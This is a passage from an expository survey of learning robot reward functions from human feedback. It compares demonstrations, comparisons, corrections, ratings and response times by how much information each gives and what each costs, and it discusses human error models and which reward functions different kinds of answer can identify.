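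This argument is sound for a single comparison, but for a series it assumes that choosing the best question at each step gives the best overall result, which need not be true. The 2019 paper gave a guarantee for such step-by-step choices, but the 2020 article says that information gain has no such guarantee because it lacks adaptive submodularity (roughly, that earlier answers never make a question more useful). The proof also does not cover a robot that chooses where its demonstrations start. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that in that case the best order may depend on how informative and demanding each format is.

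In simulation, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, the learned weights were consistently but only slightly closer to the true ones when the demonstration came first. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more, since one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons, depending on the task. A robot without demonstrations needed 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a task with a Fetch arm to match what DemPref achieved with one demonstration and ten comparisons.

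More demonstrations did not always help. Three were clearly better than one in the landing task, but in the driving task the advantage disappeared after about ten comparisons. In the arm task, three were worse than one. Good demonstrations are harder to produce there, and several poor ones led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

DemPref stops asking when no comparison is worth its cost, following the rule from the 2019 paper. To test the rule, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that favours easily understood questions:

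cost = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

The constant ε sets the general cost of asking. In the coffee example, A and B differ by 3 in both features, so comparing them costs ε. A and C differ by 2 in distance from the laptop and not at all in distance from the person, so comparing them costs ε − 2. In four simulated tasks, the robot stopped asking close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

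Fifteen people then taught a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while keeping its arm low and avoiding an obstacle. Each trained it twice, once using IRL with five demonstrations and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The experimenters chose these numbers because the two methods had learned about equally well with them from simulated users. But the real participants judged the robot trained with DemPref better at the task significantly more often, and more of them wanted to use DemPref again.

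Many participants had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. The IRL robot sometimes did not try to reach the goal, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer in one of the tests than in training. However, participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained that it took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison.

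The study shows that adding comparisons can make up for poor demonstrations, but nobody taught the robot with comparisons alone, so it does not show that the demonstrations were useful. The evidence that demonstrations help comes from the simulations, in which a planner with access to the true reward function produced them.

### Choosing the format at every step

INQUIRE does not fix the order. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE* (2022), let the robot choose between four formats before each question: a demonstration, a comparison, a correction and a yes-or-no judgement of one trajectory. To put them on the same scale, they treat each answer as accepting some trajectories and rejecting others:

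| Answer | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The one demonstrated | All others from the same start |
| Comparison | The one chosen | The other one |
| Correction | The corrected version | The robot's original |
| "Yes" | The one shown | All others |
| "No" | All others | The one shown |

The probability of an answer is the sum of exp(β·R(ξ)) over the accepted trajectories, divided by the same sum over the accepted and rejected ones together. The robot approximates "all others" with a random sample. It computes the exponentials once and reuses them for every format, which keeps the calculation manageable. It then finds the most informative question in each format and asks the one with the highest

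information gain / log(cost)

Fitzgerald and colleagues assign illustrative costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes-or-no judgement. The logarithm shrinks the differences between these costs, so a demonstration costs four times as much as a yes-or-no judgement but needs to provide only 1.9 times as much information.

Dividing by the logarithm of the cost can lead to the wrong choice. With the four coffee users, a demonstration scores 1.5/ln 20 = 0.50 and a comparison scores 1/ln 10 = 0.43, so a robot choosing between them would ask for the demonstration. Identifying the user this way costs 25 on average, because half the time the robot also needs a comparison, whereas two comparisons would cost 20. Dividing by the cost itself would have given the comparison the higher score, at 0.10 bits per unit of cost against 0.075 for the demonstration.

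Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, with 20 questions each. When every format cost the same and demonstrations were available, the robot asked for one demonstration and then almost only for comparisons. DemPref uses the same order, but INQUIRE had no instructions to follow it. In a problem without demonstrations, the robot asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then switched to comparisons. With the costs above, it asked many more yes-or-no questions.

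On average over the four problems, INQUIRE learned more accurate weights than DemPref or any method that used a single format. Its advantage was greatest when every question had to begin from the same state. In that case, repeated demonstrations were nearly identical, and DemPref always asked for demonstrations in its first three questions.

Two features of the experiment favoured INQUIRE. The version of DemPref it was compared with chose comparisons by volume removal, so part of the difference may come from how the methods chose comparisons rather than from the formats they used. The simulated teacher also gave the best answer available in every format, and INQUIRE assumed a very reliable person, with β = 20 throughout. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that real people make different kinds of mistakes in different formats. An imperfect demonstration may still be adequate, but a person who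 says "yes" by mistake tells the robot the opposite of what they meant.

### Information per second

Instead of assigning costs by hand, researchers can measure how long people take to answer. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, did this for a program that learns to classify words as positive or negative. This is not reward learning, but the trade-off between formats is the same. They maximised

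information rate = expected information / expected time to answer

The program could ask the person to label one word, to pick the most positive (or most negative) word from a list and label it, or to rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. With four words, the ranking question has 120 possible answers (24 orders times five places for the boundary), so each answer can give up to 6.9 bits of information.

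Crowdworkers answered questions with lists of different lengths, and their times fitted straight lines. With n words, picking one took about 4.01 + 0.63n seconds, while ranking took about 4.41n − 0.32 seconds. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then simulated how many questions the program needed to classify 75% of words correctly. Multiplying the number of questions by the time for each gives the total time:

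| | Label one word | Pick one of four | Rank four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most information possible | 1 bit | 3 bits | 6.9 bits |
| Time per question | 4.4 s | 6.5 s | 17.3 s |
| Questions needed | 1,310 | 468 | 191 |
| Total time | 95 min | 51 min | 55 min |

Ranking four words reduced the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%. Picking one of four needed more than twice as many questions as ranking but took slightly less time.

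The information rate also depends on the length of the list. For picking, it was highest with three words. The program learned more per question from a list of ten, but less per second. For ranking, the rate kept rising up to ten words, the longest list considered. Choosing the format by information rate, which here meant ranking ten words, reduced the total time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. In all these comparisons, the program also chose which words to ask about.

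The answers came from simulated annotators based on people's earlier ratings of the words, so the saving was calculated from real answering times and simulated answers. The best format also depends on how quickly people can take in the options. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues changed the assumed answering times, picking one of two words became the best format. People can read ten words at a glance, but watching ten robot trajectories of ten seconds each would take 100 seconds before they could start ranking them.

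### Comparing what the demonstrations left vague

DemPref uses all the information in a demonstration, including what it wrongly suggests about features the person neglected. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues remove the misleading part before asking for comparisons. Their robot first identifies the neglected and the irrelevant features, as in their earlier work, and then proceeds as follows:

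1. It works out a belief about the weights from the demonstrations and approximates it with a Gaussian distribution.
2. For the features that the person demonstrated well, it keeps this belief.
3. For the neglected features, it discards the belief and treats all weights as equally plausible.
4. For the irrelevant features, it sets the expected weight to zero. It asks a language model ten times whether each feature matters, and the more often the model answers "irrelevant", the more firmly the robot holds the weight near zero.
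5. It asks for the comparisons with the highest information gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laptop-minded user paid no attention to the person while demonstrating, and that the cup happened to stay away from an apple:

| Feature | True weight | Belief from demonstrations | Corrected belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.8 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from person | 0.6 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | Any value |
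| Distance from apple | 0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

Standard active preference learning (APL) would start from the middle column. The true weight for the person is five standard deviations from the robot's estimate, so the first few answers would go to correcting that error. With the corrected belief, nearly all the uncertainty is about the person, so maximizing information gain automatically leads the robot to offer trajectories that differ with respect to the person.

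The robot also tells the user which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it. When it interprets the answer, it sets β to zero for every other feature, as if the user had ignored those features.

Merker and colleagues simulated two scenes, one with the coffee cup and one in which the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. They measured the true reward of the trajectories the robot considered best. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the corrected belief improved on standard APL by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance from the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than standard APL but worse than the full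 method, so much of the benefit came from discarding the misleading belief about the neglected features.

The method starts out worse if the robot wrongly concludes that the user neglected a feature, because it then discards good information. In simulations with one neglected feature, telling the user what to focus on helped at first, but performance declined as the robot asked more questions. Someone who looks only at the distance from the person can teach the robot that this distance matters, but not how much it matters compared with the laptop.

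Twelve people then answered ten comparisons about simulated coffee trajectories for each of two tasks in each of four conditions. The earlier demonstrations had neglected the laptop in one task and the person in the other. The corrected belief and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. With the explanation, people found the questions easier and understood their purpose better, and their workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. But they did not significantly prefer the explanations. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

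The study tested the method under favourable conditions. A program had produced the demonstrations, the robot always had correct information about which feature the demonstrations neglected, and the experimenters told participants what the robot should achieve. The results therefore show how well people can convey a goal they have been given, which may be easier than working out and conveying their own.

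Merker and colleagues also compared the effort with that of the 12 people in their earlier study who had guided a real arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. This difference was significant but unsurprising, since the people making comparisons only had to click a button. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference was not significant with groups of this size. Excluding physical demand, workload averaged 20.1 and 22.7. Comparisons therefore required less physical work, but there is little evidence that they were less demanding mentally.

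### When the model of the person is wrong

A system that chooses between formats uses its model of the person both to choose the question and to interpret the answer. If the model is wrong about one format, the system may ask for the wrong kind of answer and also misread it.

The four coffee users show how large the effect can be once they make mistakes. The expected information depends on their rationality parameter β:

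| | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.16 bits | 1.46 bits |
| Comparison of A with B | 0.21 bits | 0.86 bits |

A demonstration is better than a comparison when the user is reliable, but worse when the user is unreliable. Suppose the user is good at comparing (β = 5) but bad at steering the arm (β = 0.5), and the system assumes β = 5 for both. It will ask for a demonstration because it calculates an expected gain of 1.46 bits, but with the correct β the expected gain is only 0.16 bits, compared with 0.86 bits for a comparison.

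The system will also rely too heavily on the demonstration. A laptop-minded user who steers this badly shows route B about 30% of the time. After seeing route B, the system would assign a 99% probability to the user caring only about the laptop, and the probability of the correct weights would fall from 25% to 0.7%. With the right β, the probability of the correct weights would have been about 26%.

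Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated grid worlds. When people were equally reliable in every format, demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β. Their explanation is that an unreliable demonstrator chooses almost at random from many routes, most of which reveal little, while the system can restrict a comparison to two informative routes. They conclude that starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is not a safe general rule. INQUIRE arrived at that order with a perfect teacher and a β of 20, conditions in which demonstrations should do best.

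They also tested whether using the correct values of β matters more when choosing the questions or when interpreting the answers. In one simulation, people were very unreliable at demonstrating (β = 0.1) and very reliable at comparing (β = 10). Using the correct values to choose the questions made a large difference, because a system that assumed β = 1 undervalued comparisons. In another, the system overestimated everyone's reliability, and using the correct values to interpret the answers mattered more.

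The proposed remedy is to measure β for each person and format. The experimenters give the person a known reward function, ask for demonstrations and comparisons that follow it, and find the β that best explains the responses. Seven people tried this in a grid world with slippery controls, which made demonstrating difficult. Measuring β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the system chose between the formats.

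The study is small, and its controls were designed to make one format harder. Calibration also requires people to act on a goal someone else has given them, and it takes time that could have gone to real questions. A single number also cannot describe every kind of mistake, and measuring β did not help in simulations of people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

Even a correct β cannot compensate for a missing feature. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) simulated 500 users who each gave DemPref one demonstration and ten comparisons. When the robot was given only two of the three features that mattered, its performance got worse with more comparisons, because it attributed answers about the missing feature to the other two.

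## How much an answer tells, given human error and time

A system that chooses between formats needs an estimate of how much information each kind of answer provides. Daniel and colleagues argued for ratings, saying that a number can carry several bits and a comparison at most one. These are upper limits, and the actual amount depends on how often people answer wrongly. Time also matters, because people can answer twice as many questions in a format that takes half as long.

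### Why a score seems to contain a comparison

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, seems to prove that scores always tell more. Suppose a signal Y gives some information about an unknown quantity X, and someone calculates Z from Y without looking at X again. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the information that Y gives about X, in bits. A calculation can lose information but cannot create any. Now let X be the true rewards of two trajectories and Y the user's scores for them. If the coffee user gives A a 5 and B a 6, the system can work out that the user prefers B. It cannot work out the scores from the preference. It seems to follow that asking for scores is always at least as good as asking for a comparison.

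*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) sets out this argument and shows where it goes wrong. The inequality is correct, but it applies only to preferences calculated from scores. A user who compares A with B directly evaluates both again, and may judge the difference more accurately than by scoring each separately.

In the coffee example, suppose again that the error in each score has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores then has an error of √2 ≈ 1.41. B is better than A by 0.6, so the scores put B ahead with a probability of 66%. If the user can judge the difference with an error of only 0.5 when the two runs are side by side, they pick B 88% of the time. Experiments have to test whether people are more accurate when they compare.

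### Seven tasks, scored or compared

Shah and colleagues gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to one of two versions. In the scoring version, the worker entered a number for every item, such as the distance between two cities. In the comparing version, the worker saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. To measure both versions in the same way, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score. They counted a tie as half an error.

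In the 2014 paper, comparing had the lower error in all seven tasks, with 17% against 46% for city distances and 29% against 31% for advertising taglines. A sequel, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), revised many of these figures:

| Task | Items | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
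| Ages from photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 8 | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 20 | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of taglines | 10 | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

The times are medians for the whole task. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other.

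After the revision, comparing has the lower error in six tasks instead of seven, and the large gap for distances has shrunk to three points. The exception is taglines, one of the two tasks that most resemble reward learning, because it asks for an opinion. Comparing has a clear advantage for circles and piano notes. In the other tasks the gap is four points or less, which could easily be chance with about 50 people per version.

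Comparing was faster in every task, but the two versions did not require the same number of answers. Scoring took one answer per item. Shah and colleagues do not state how many pairs the other version contained, but for three tasks they later combined the comparisons into a single scale. This is possible only if the pairs link all the items together, which takes at least one pair fewer than there are items. Dividing the times accordingly gives:

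| Task | Time per score | Time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 9.0 s | at most 5.6 s |
| Piano notes | 13.4 s | at most 7.3 s |
| Spelling | 65.6 s | at most 45.1 s |

A comparison therefore took at most about 55 to 70% as long as a score, even though it involved two items. This may be partly because items appeared in more than one pair, so a worker who had already counted the mistakes in a paragraph could reuse the count. For the photographs, the ten faces made at least five pairs, so a comparison took at most 6.2 seconds, compared with 7 for a score. For circles, search results and taglines, comparisons could have been slower than scores if each item appeared in only one pair.

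### What is left after the errors

If both answers to a comparison are equally likely beforehand, and the person is wrong with the same probability p for every pair, the answer gives 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the entropy from the section on comparisons. A comparison of circles, which people get wrong 6% of the time, gives 0.67 bits. A spelling comparison, which they get wrong 40% of the time, gives only 0.03, so it would take more than 20 of these to provide as much information as one comparison of circles.

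For scores, we can use the earlier formula, ½ · log₂(1 + s²/σ²), where s is the spread of the true values and σ the error in a score. The experiment does not report σ directly, but we can estimate it from how often the scores put two items in the wrong order. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the probability of a wrong order is

p = arctan(σ/s) / π

Putting this into the formula gives a simple result:

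I = −log₂ sin(π·p)

| Task | Comparison wrong | Information | Scores in wrong order | Information per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% | 0.67 bits | 17% | 0.97 bits |
| Ages | 13% | 0.44 bits | 17% | 0.97 bits |
| Distances | 17% | 0.34 bits | 20% | 0.77 bits |
| Piano notes | 20% | 0.28 bits | 29% | 0.34 bits |
| Spelling | 40% | 0.03 bits | 42% | 0.05 bits |

By this estimate, a score still provides more information than a comparison, but none of the scores provides as much as one bit. Measured per minute, the advantage shrinks or disappears. For distances, scoring provides about 5.1 bits a minute and comparing provides at least 3.7. For piano notes, the rates are 1.5 for scoring and at least 2.3 for comparing. For spelling, both rates are about 0.04.

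These figures are rough, and the assumptions favour scores. People probably make most of their errors on nearly equal pairs, in which case a comparison that is wrong 17% of the time gives nearly 0.5 bits instead of 0.34. The estimate for scores ignores any bias that affects all of a person's scores alike, because such a bias does not change their order. The two columns also measure slightly different things, since a score is about one item and a comparison is about the difference between two.

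Noise also reduces the information in more elaborate answers. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, whose program asked people to pick from a list of words or rank the words in it, calculated that longer lists add little information when people's judgements are noisy.

### When comparing gives the better estimate

Anyone who collects many answers cares about the final estimate more than about single answers. Shah and colleagues therefore asked how accurately one can estimate the quality of d items from n answers. They assumed normally distributed errors, with standard deviation σ_c for a score and σ for a judgement of the difference between two items. In the scoring case people score each item equally often, and in the comparing case they compare each pair equally often. The measure is the average squared error per item that the best method can guarantee in the worst case:

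scoring: σ_c² · d/n

comparing: between 0.0008·κ · σ² · d/n and (5/κ²) · σ² · d/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average.

Every expression contains the factor d/n, so doubling the number of answers halves the error in either format, and doubling the number of items doubles it. Which format is better therefore depends only on the noise levels and the range of qualities. A format that is better for a hundred answers is also better for a million, and one-bit answers do not fall further behind as the number of items grows.

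However, the constants are too loose to settle whether comparing or scoring is better. With B = σ = 1, κ is about 0.022, and the lower and upper limits for comparing are 0.000018·σ²·d/n and about 10,000·σ²·d/n. These limits guarantee that comparing is better only if the error in a score is more than 100 times the error in a comparison, and that scoring is better only if the error in a score is less than about 1/240 of the error in a comparison. All realistic cases fall between these two ratios. In simulations, the constant for comparing was between 0 and 9. The sequel leaves the exact boundary open, and *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, by Lee and Courtade, later improved the lower limits.

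For items of nearly equal quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives a much more precise answer. The error from comparisons is then about (π/4)·σ²·d/n, which is lower than the error from scores if σ is less than about 1.13·σ_c. Someone who compared two items by scoring both in their head and subtracting would have a σ of 1.41·σ_c, so asking them for the scores would be better. People's σ must be at least 20% lower than that for a comparison to be more informative than a score.

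The experiments establish less than this. The 2015 preprint concluded from the lower error rates that σ is smaller than σ_c, but Shah and the same co-authors corrected this in the 2016 journal version, which concludes only that σ is smaller than √2·σ_c. If σ is between 1.13 and 1.41 times σ_c, direct comparisons contain fewer errors than comparisons derived from scores, but the scores still give a better estimate.

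The accuracy of estimates from comparisons also depends on which pairs people see. If they compare only neighbours in a chain (the first item with the second, the second with the third and so on), the errors add up along the chain. The sequel proves that the total squared error can then grow at least as fast as the cube of the number of items, instead of the square. Comparing every pair avoids this, and so does comparing each item with one common reference. Experiments on circles, ages and distances, with 140 workers each, broadly confirmed the pattern, and the chain did worst. Scores do not have this problem because people score each item separately.

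The sequel finds that when people pick the best of several items instead of two, the number of options changes only the constants. It considers only small sets, citing psychologists' advice to offer no more than seven options.

### Pooling five people's answers

Shah and colleagues also combined real answers from several people. For each of three tasks, they drew five scorers and five comparers at random, estimated all the values from each group's answers, and repeated this 100 times. Before measuring the error, they rescaled the estimates and the true values to the same range, so overestimating every distance by the same factor did not add to a group's error.

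| | Spelling | Distances | Piano notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, comparing | 0.358 | 0.168 | 0.444 |
| Squared error, scoring | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.508 |
| Rank correlation, comparing | 0.277 | 0.547 | 0.513 |
| Rank correlation, scoring | 0.129 | 0.085 | 0.304 |

A Kendall's tau (rank correlation) of 1 means that the estimated order is perfect, and 0 means that it is no better than chance. By this measure, comparing produced the better order in all three tasks. Comparing also had lower squared error on distances and piano notes. Scoring had slightly lower squared error on spelling, but the difference was tiny compared with the variation between draws. These results are for equal numbers of people, and because comparers finished sooner, equal working time would have favoured comparing more.

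The sequel repeats these figures, although it had lowered the error of the scores for distances from 46% to 20%. A rank correlation of 0.085 means that about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order, which matches the old error rate but is hard to reconcile with the new one. The pooled figure for distances may therefore rest on the uncorrected data. The figures for piano notes do not have this problem and show a smaller advantage for comparing.

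Wang and Shah (2020), in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, proved that methods using people's scores can beat every method that uses only the rankings derived from those scores. This holds even if each person distorts the scale arbitrarily, as long as their scores still agree with their ranking. The data processing inequality applies here because the ranking is derived from the scores without a fresh look at the items. If scores have already been collected, it is therefore better to keep them than to reduce them to a ranking.

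One can also ask people for both estimates and rankings. In *Enhancing Collective Estimates by Aggregating Cardinal and Ordinal Inputs*, Kemmer, Yoo and colleagues asked 300 people to estimate the number of dots in images and to rank the images. Combining the two kinds of answer improved both the collective ranking and the collective estimates.

### Judging answers from language models

Counting dots or mistakes has a correct answer, while judging a chatbot's reply usually involves several standards at once. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Separately, they collected comparisons of the same answers, with "equal" as a third option. They then converted the ratings into comparisons and checked 500 pairs:

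| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons disagreed in about 60% of cases. Ties, which whole-number ratings produce easily, account for three quarters of the disagreement. About 80% of the answers received more than 4 points, and many received the full 7. Among the pairs with a clear preference in both formats, the two contradicted each other 34% of the time. Even allowing for ties, the overall agreement of about 40% is poor, because about 33% of the verdicts would have agreed by chance if the formats were unrelated.

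The format may not be why ratings and comparisons disagree. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point where only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same measure, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. Changing the format thus seems to make about as much difference as changing the person, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because only the first uses a majority of three as its standard.

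A test that used the same judge for both formats gives better evidence that the format affects verdicts. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, judge some 42,000 pairs in both formats. Its verdicts matched in 42% of cases, and 38% of its clear preferences contradicted each other. Explanations from the human judges suggest that verdicts differ partly because seeing two answers side by side can change which quality people notice. In one example, those who compared two answers chose the denser one because the other seemed dull, while those who rated them marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions.

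Other studies show how much people differ when they rate a language model's answers. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers rated answers from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using a scoring guide and a reference answer worth 5 points. Two raters gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, and they differed by more than two points in 17.1% of cases. They agreed more often on poor answers than on good ones, which is a problem for training because an improved system produces mostly good answers.

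Part of the variation comes from how people use the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both by comparing items and by scoring them from 1 to 5. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts' individual rankings were slightly but consistently closer to the group's when they compared (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they scored (0.71 to 0.87). Experts also differed in how they compared. Some never declared a tie, while one did so in over a quarter of cases, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group.

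People can each answer consistently even when they disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two model answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average and never by more than one point. Agreement between people was much lower, at 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

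The first result matters for a robot that serves one owner, and it suggests that an individual's ratings can be quite precise. A company that pools ratings from many people faces the second, and should not treat all the variation as error. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of many answers to open-ended questions, along with comparisons, on the view that several answers may be equally valid. If half the raters love a poem and half dislike it, an average score describes neither group, and a majority vote between two poems has the same defect.

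The speed advantage of comparing may also be smaller for text. Annotators for *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (2023) estimated spending about 40 seconds scoring each short response. If most of that time goes into reading, comparing two responses takes about as long as scoring both but gives one answer instead of two. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for ten responses to 4,950 for a hundred. *Baby Bear* (2024) therefore looked for the best way to score items one at a time, and found that a simple slider was the most reliable and efficient for judging sentiment and dialogues.

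### What the time taken reveals

A comparison gives more information if the system also records how long the person took to choose. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem equally good. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of shoppers, who quickly skip products they are sure they do not want. Response times could therefore indicate how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not, without a rating scale.

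The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from cognitive psychology. Here a decision is a running total of noisy evidence that drifts towards the better option. The person answers when the total reaches a limit on either side. Let u be the strength of the preference, which sets the speed of the drift, and a the amount of evidence the person requires. In the simplest version, with noise of variance 1, the chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

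P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2·a·u))

T = (a/u) · tanh(a·u)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the preference grows. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with 2a in the place of β. With a = 1, the two formulas give:

| Strength of preference u | Chooses the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
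| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.25 |

When u rises from 0.5 to 1, the choices change noticeably and the time falls by less than a fifth. When it rises from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change, but the time falls by almost half. Response times therefore add the most information where preferences are strong, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* confirms in theory and in experiments. To estimate the preference, a program can record +1 for one option and −1 for the other, then divide the average choice by the average time. The result is u/a, the strength of the preference divided by a constant for each person.

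This suits active preference learning well, because the questions with the highest information gain are often about strong preferences. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times take almost no effort to collect and do not disturb the person. With its method, small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned reward. Some evidence suggests that the link holds outside the theory. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites findings that response times often correlate with the differences in reward that models learn from the choices alone.

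However, the formulas cover only the time spent deciding, while a recorded time also includes reading, moving the mouse and any interruption. For two long answers from a language model, reading may take minutes and the decision a few seconds, so a slow response may only mean that the texts were long. The constant a also differs between people, so a cautious person with a strong preference can take as long as a hasty person with a weak one.

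## What each kind of answer leaves undetermined

More answers average out random mistakes, but no number of answers can distinguish between two reward functions that would lead a person to give the same answers equally often. In that case, statisticians call the reward function partially identifiable.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited answers of several kinds. They treat the answers as sufficient if every remaining function leads to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy. Doubling all rewards, for example, never changes the best policy, so answers used to find that policy need not distinguish a reward function from its double.

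Another harmless change is potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for every step from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount on future rewards. Suppose the coffee arm gains 3 points when it reaches the middle of the table and loses them when it moves on. Without discounting, the total reward for a complete run stays the same. In general, the added rewards cancel along the way, and the total changes only by −Φ(starting state).

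The table gives the main results. The results for people who make mistakes assume that the system is given their rationality parameter β. The results for ratings assume that the person reports the exact total reward on a scale whose zero and units never change.

| Unlimited answers | Changes to the reward that no answer reveals |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of complete runs, no mistakes | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state; multiplying all rewards by a positive number; possibly others |
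| Comparisons of complete runs, with mistakes | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length, no mistakes | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some environments, any distortion that preserves zero and the order of the rewards |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length, with mistakes | None |
| Exact ratings of complete runs | Shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting state |
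| Demonstrations, no mistakes | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the situations the person visits |
| Demonstrations, with mistakes | Any shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |

No answer reveals the reward for a step that can never happen. The results assume that people answer every possible question many times. In practice, comparisons reveal reward differences only across the pairs that the data cover, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

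### Why mistakes can be informative

Comparisons reveal more about how much better one option is if people sometimes choose the worse one. If the coffee user picks B over A in 65% of repeated trials, the reward gap is about 0.6 under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. A user who never makes mistakes picks B every time, however small or large the gap, so their choices don't reveal its size.

How much better one outcome is than another matters when outcomes depend on chance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that also works for the coffee arm. A safe route is worth 0. A shortcut is equally likely to succeed, worth 11, or spill the coffee, worth −10. On average the shortcut is worth 0.5, so the arm should take it. If success were worth 9, the average would be −0.5 and the arm should take the safe route. In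 both cases, a person who never makes mistakes ranks success first, the safe route second and the spill last, so comparing these outcomes cannot settle which route the arm should take. A demonstration can, because the person either takes the shortcut or does not, and so can an accurate rating of each outcome.

How often the person makes mistakes would eventually settle it too. With β = 0.1, the person chooses success over the safe route 75% of the time if success is worth 11, and 71% of the time if it is worth 9. Telling these apart with 95% confidence takes about 1,400 answers to the same question. It also requires the right model of people's mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of error do not reveal the strength of a preference.

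*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) raises the same problem for language models. Correcting a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice may both produce an answer that wins nearly every comparison with the original, although the second improvement matters far more. Most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so they do not even show how often one answer beats the other. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from such data alone.

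Annotators were therefore asked how much they would pay for the better answer, which produced over 25,000 judgements. They said this took 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. This test favours the model trained on amounts, since it treats the stated amounts as the truth. The amounts were also hypothetical, because annotators did not have to pay them.

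### A constant added to every step

Suppose each step costs the coffee arm 1 point until it puts the cup down, which ends the run. Now add 2 points to the reward for every step:
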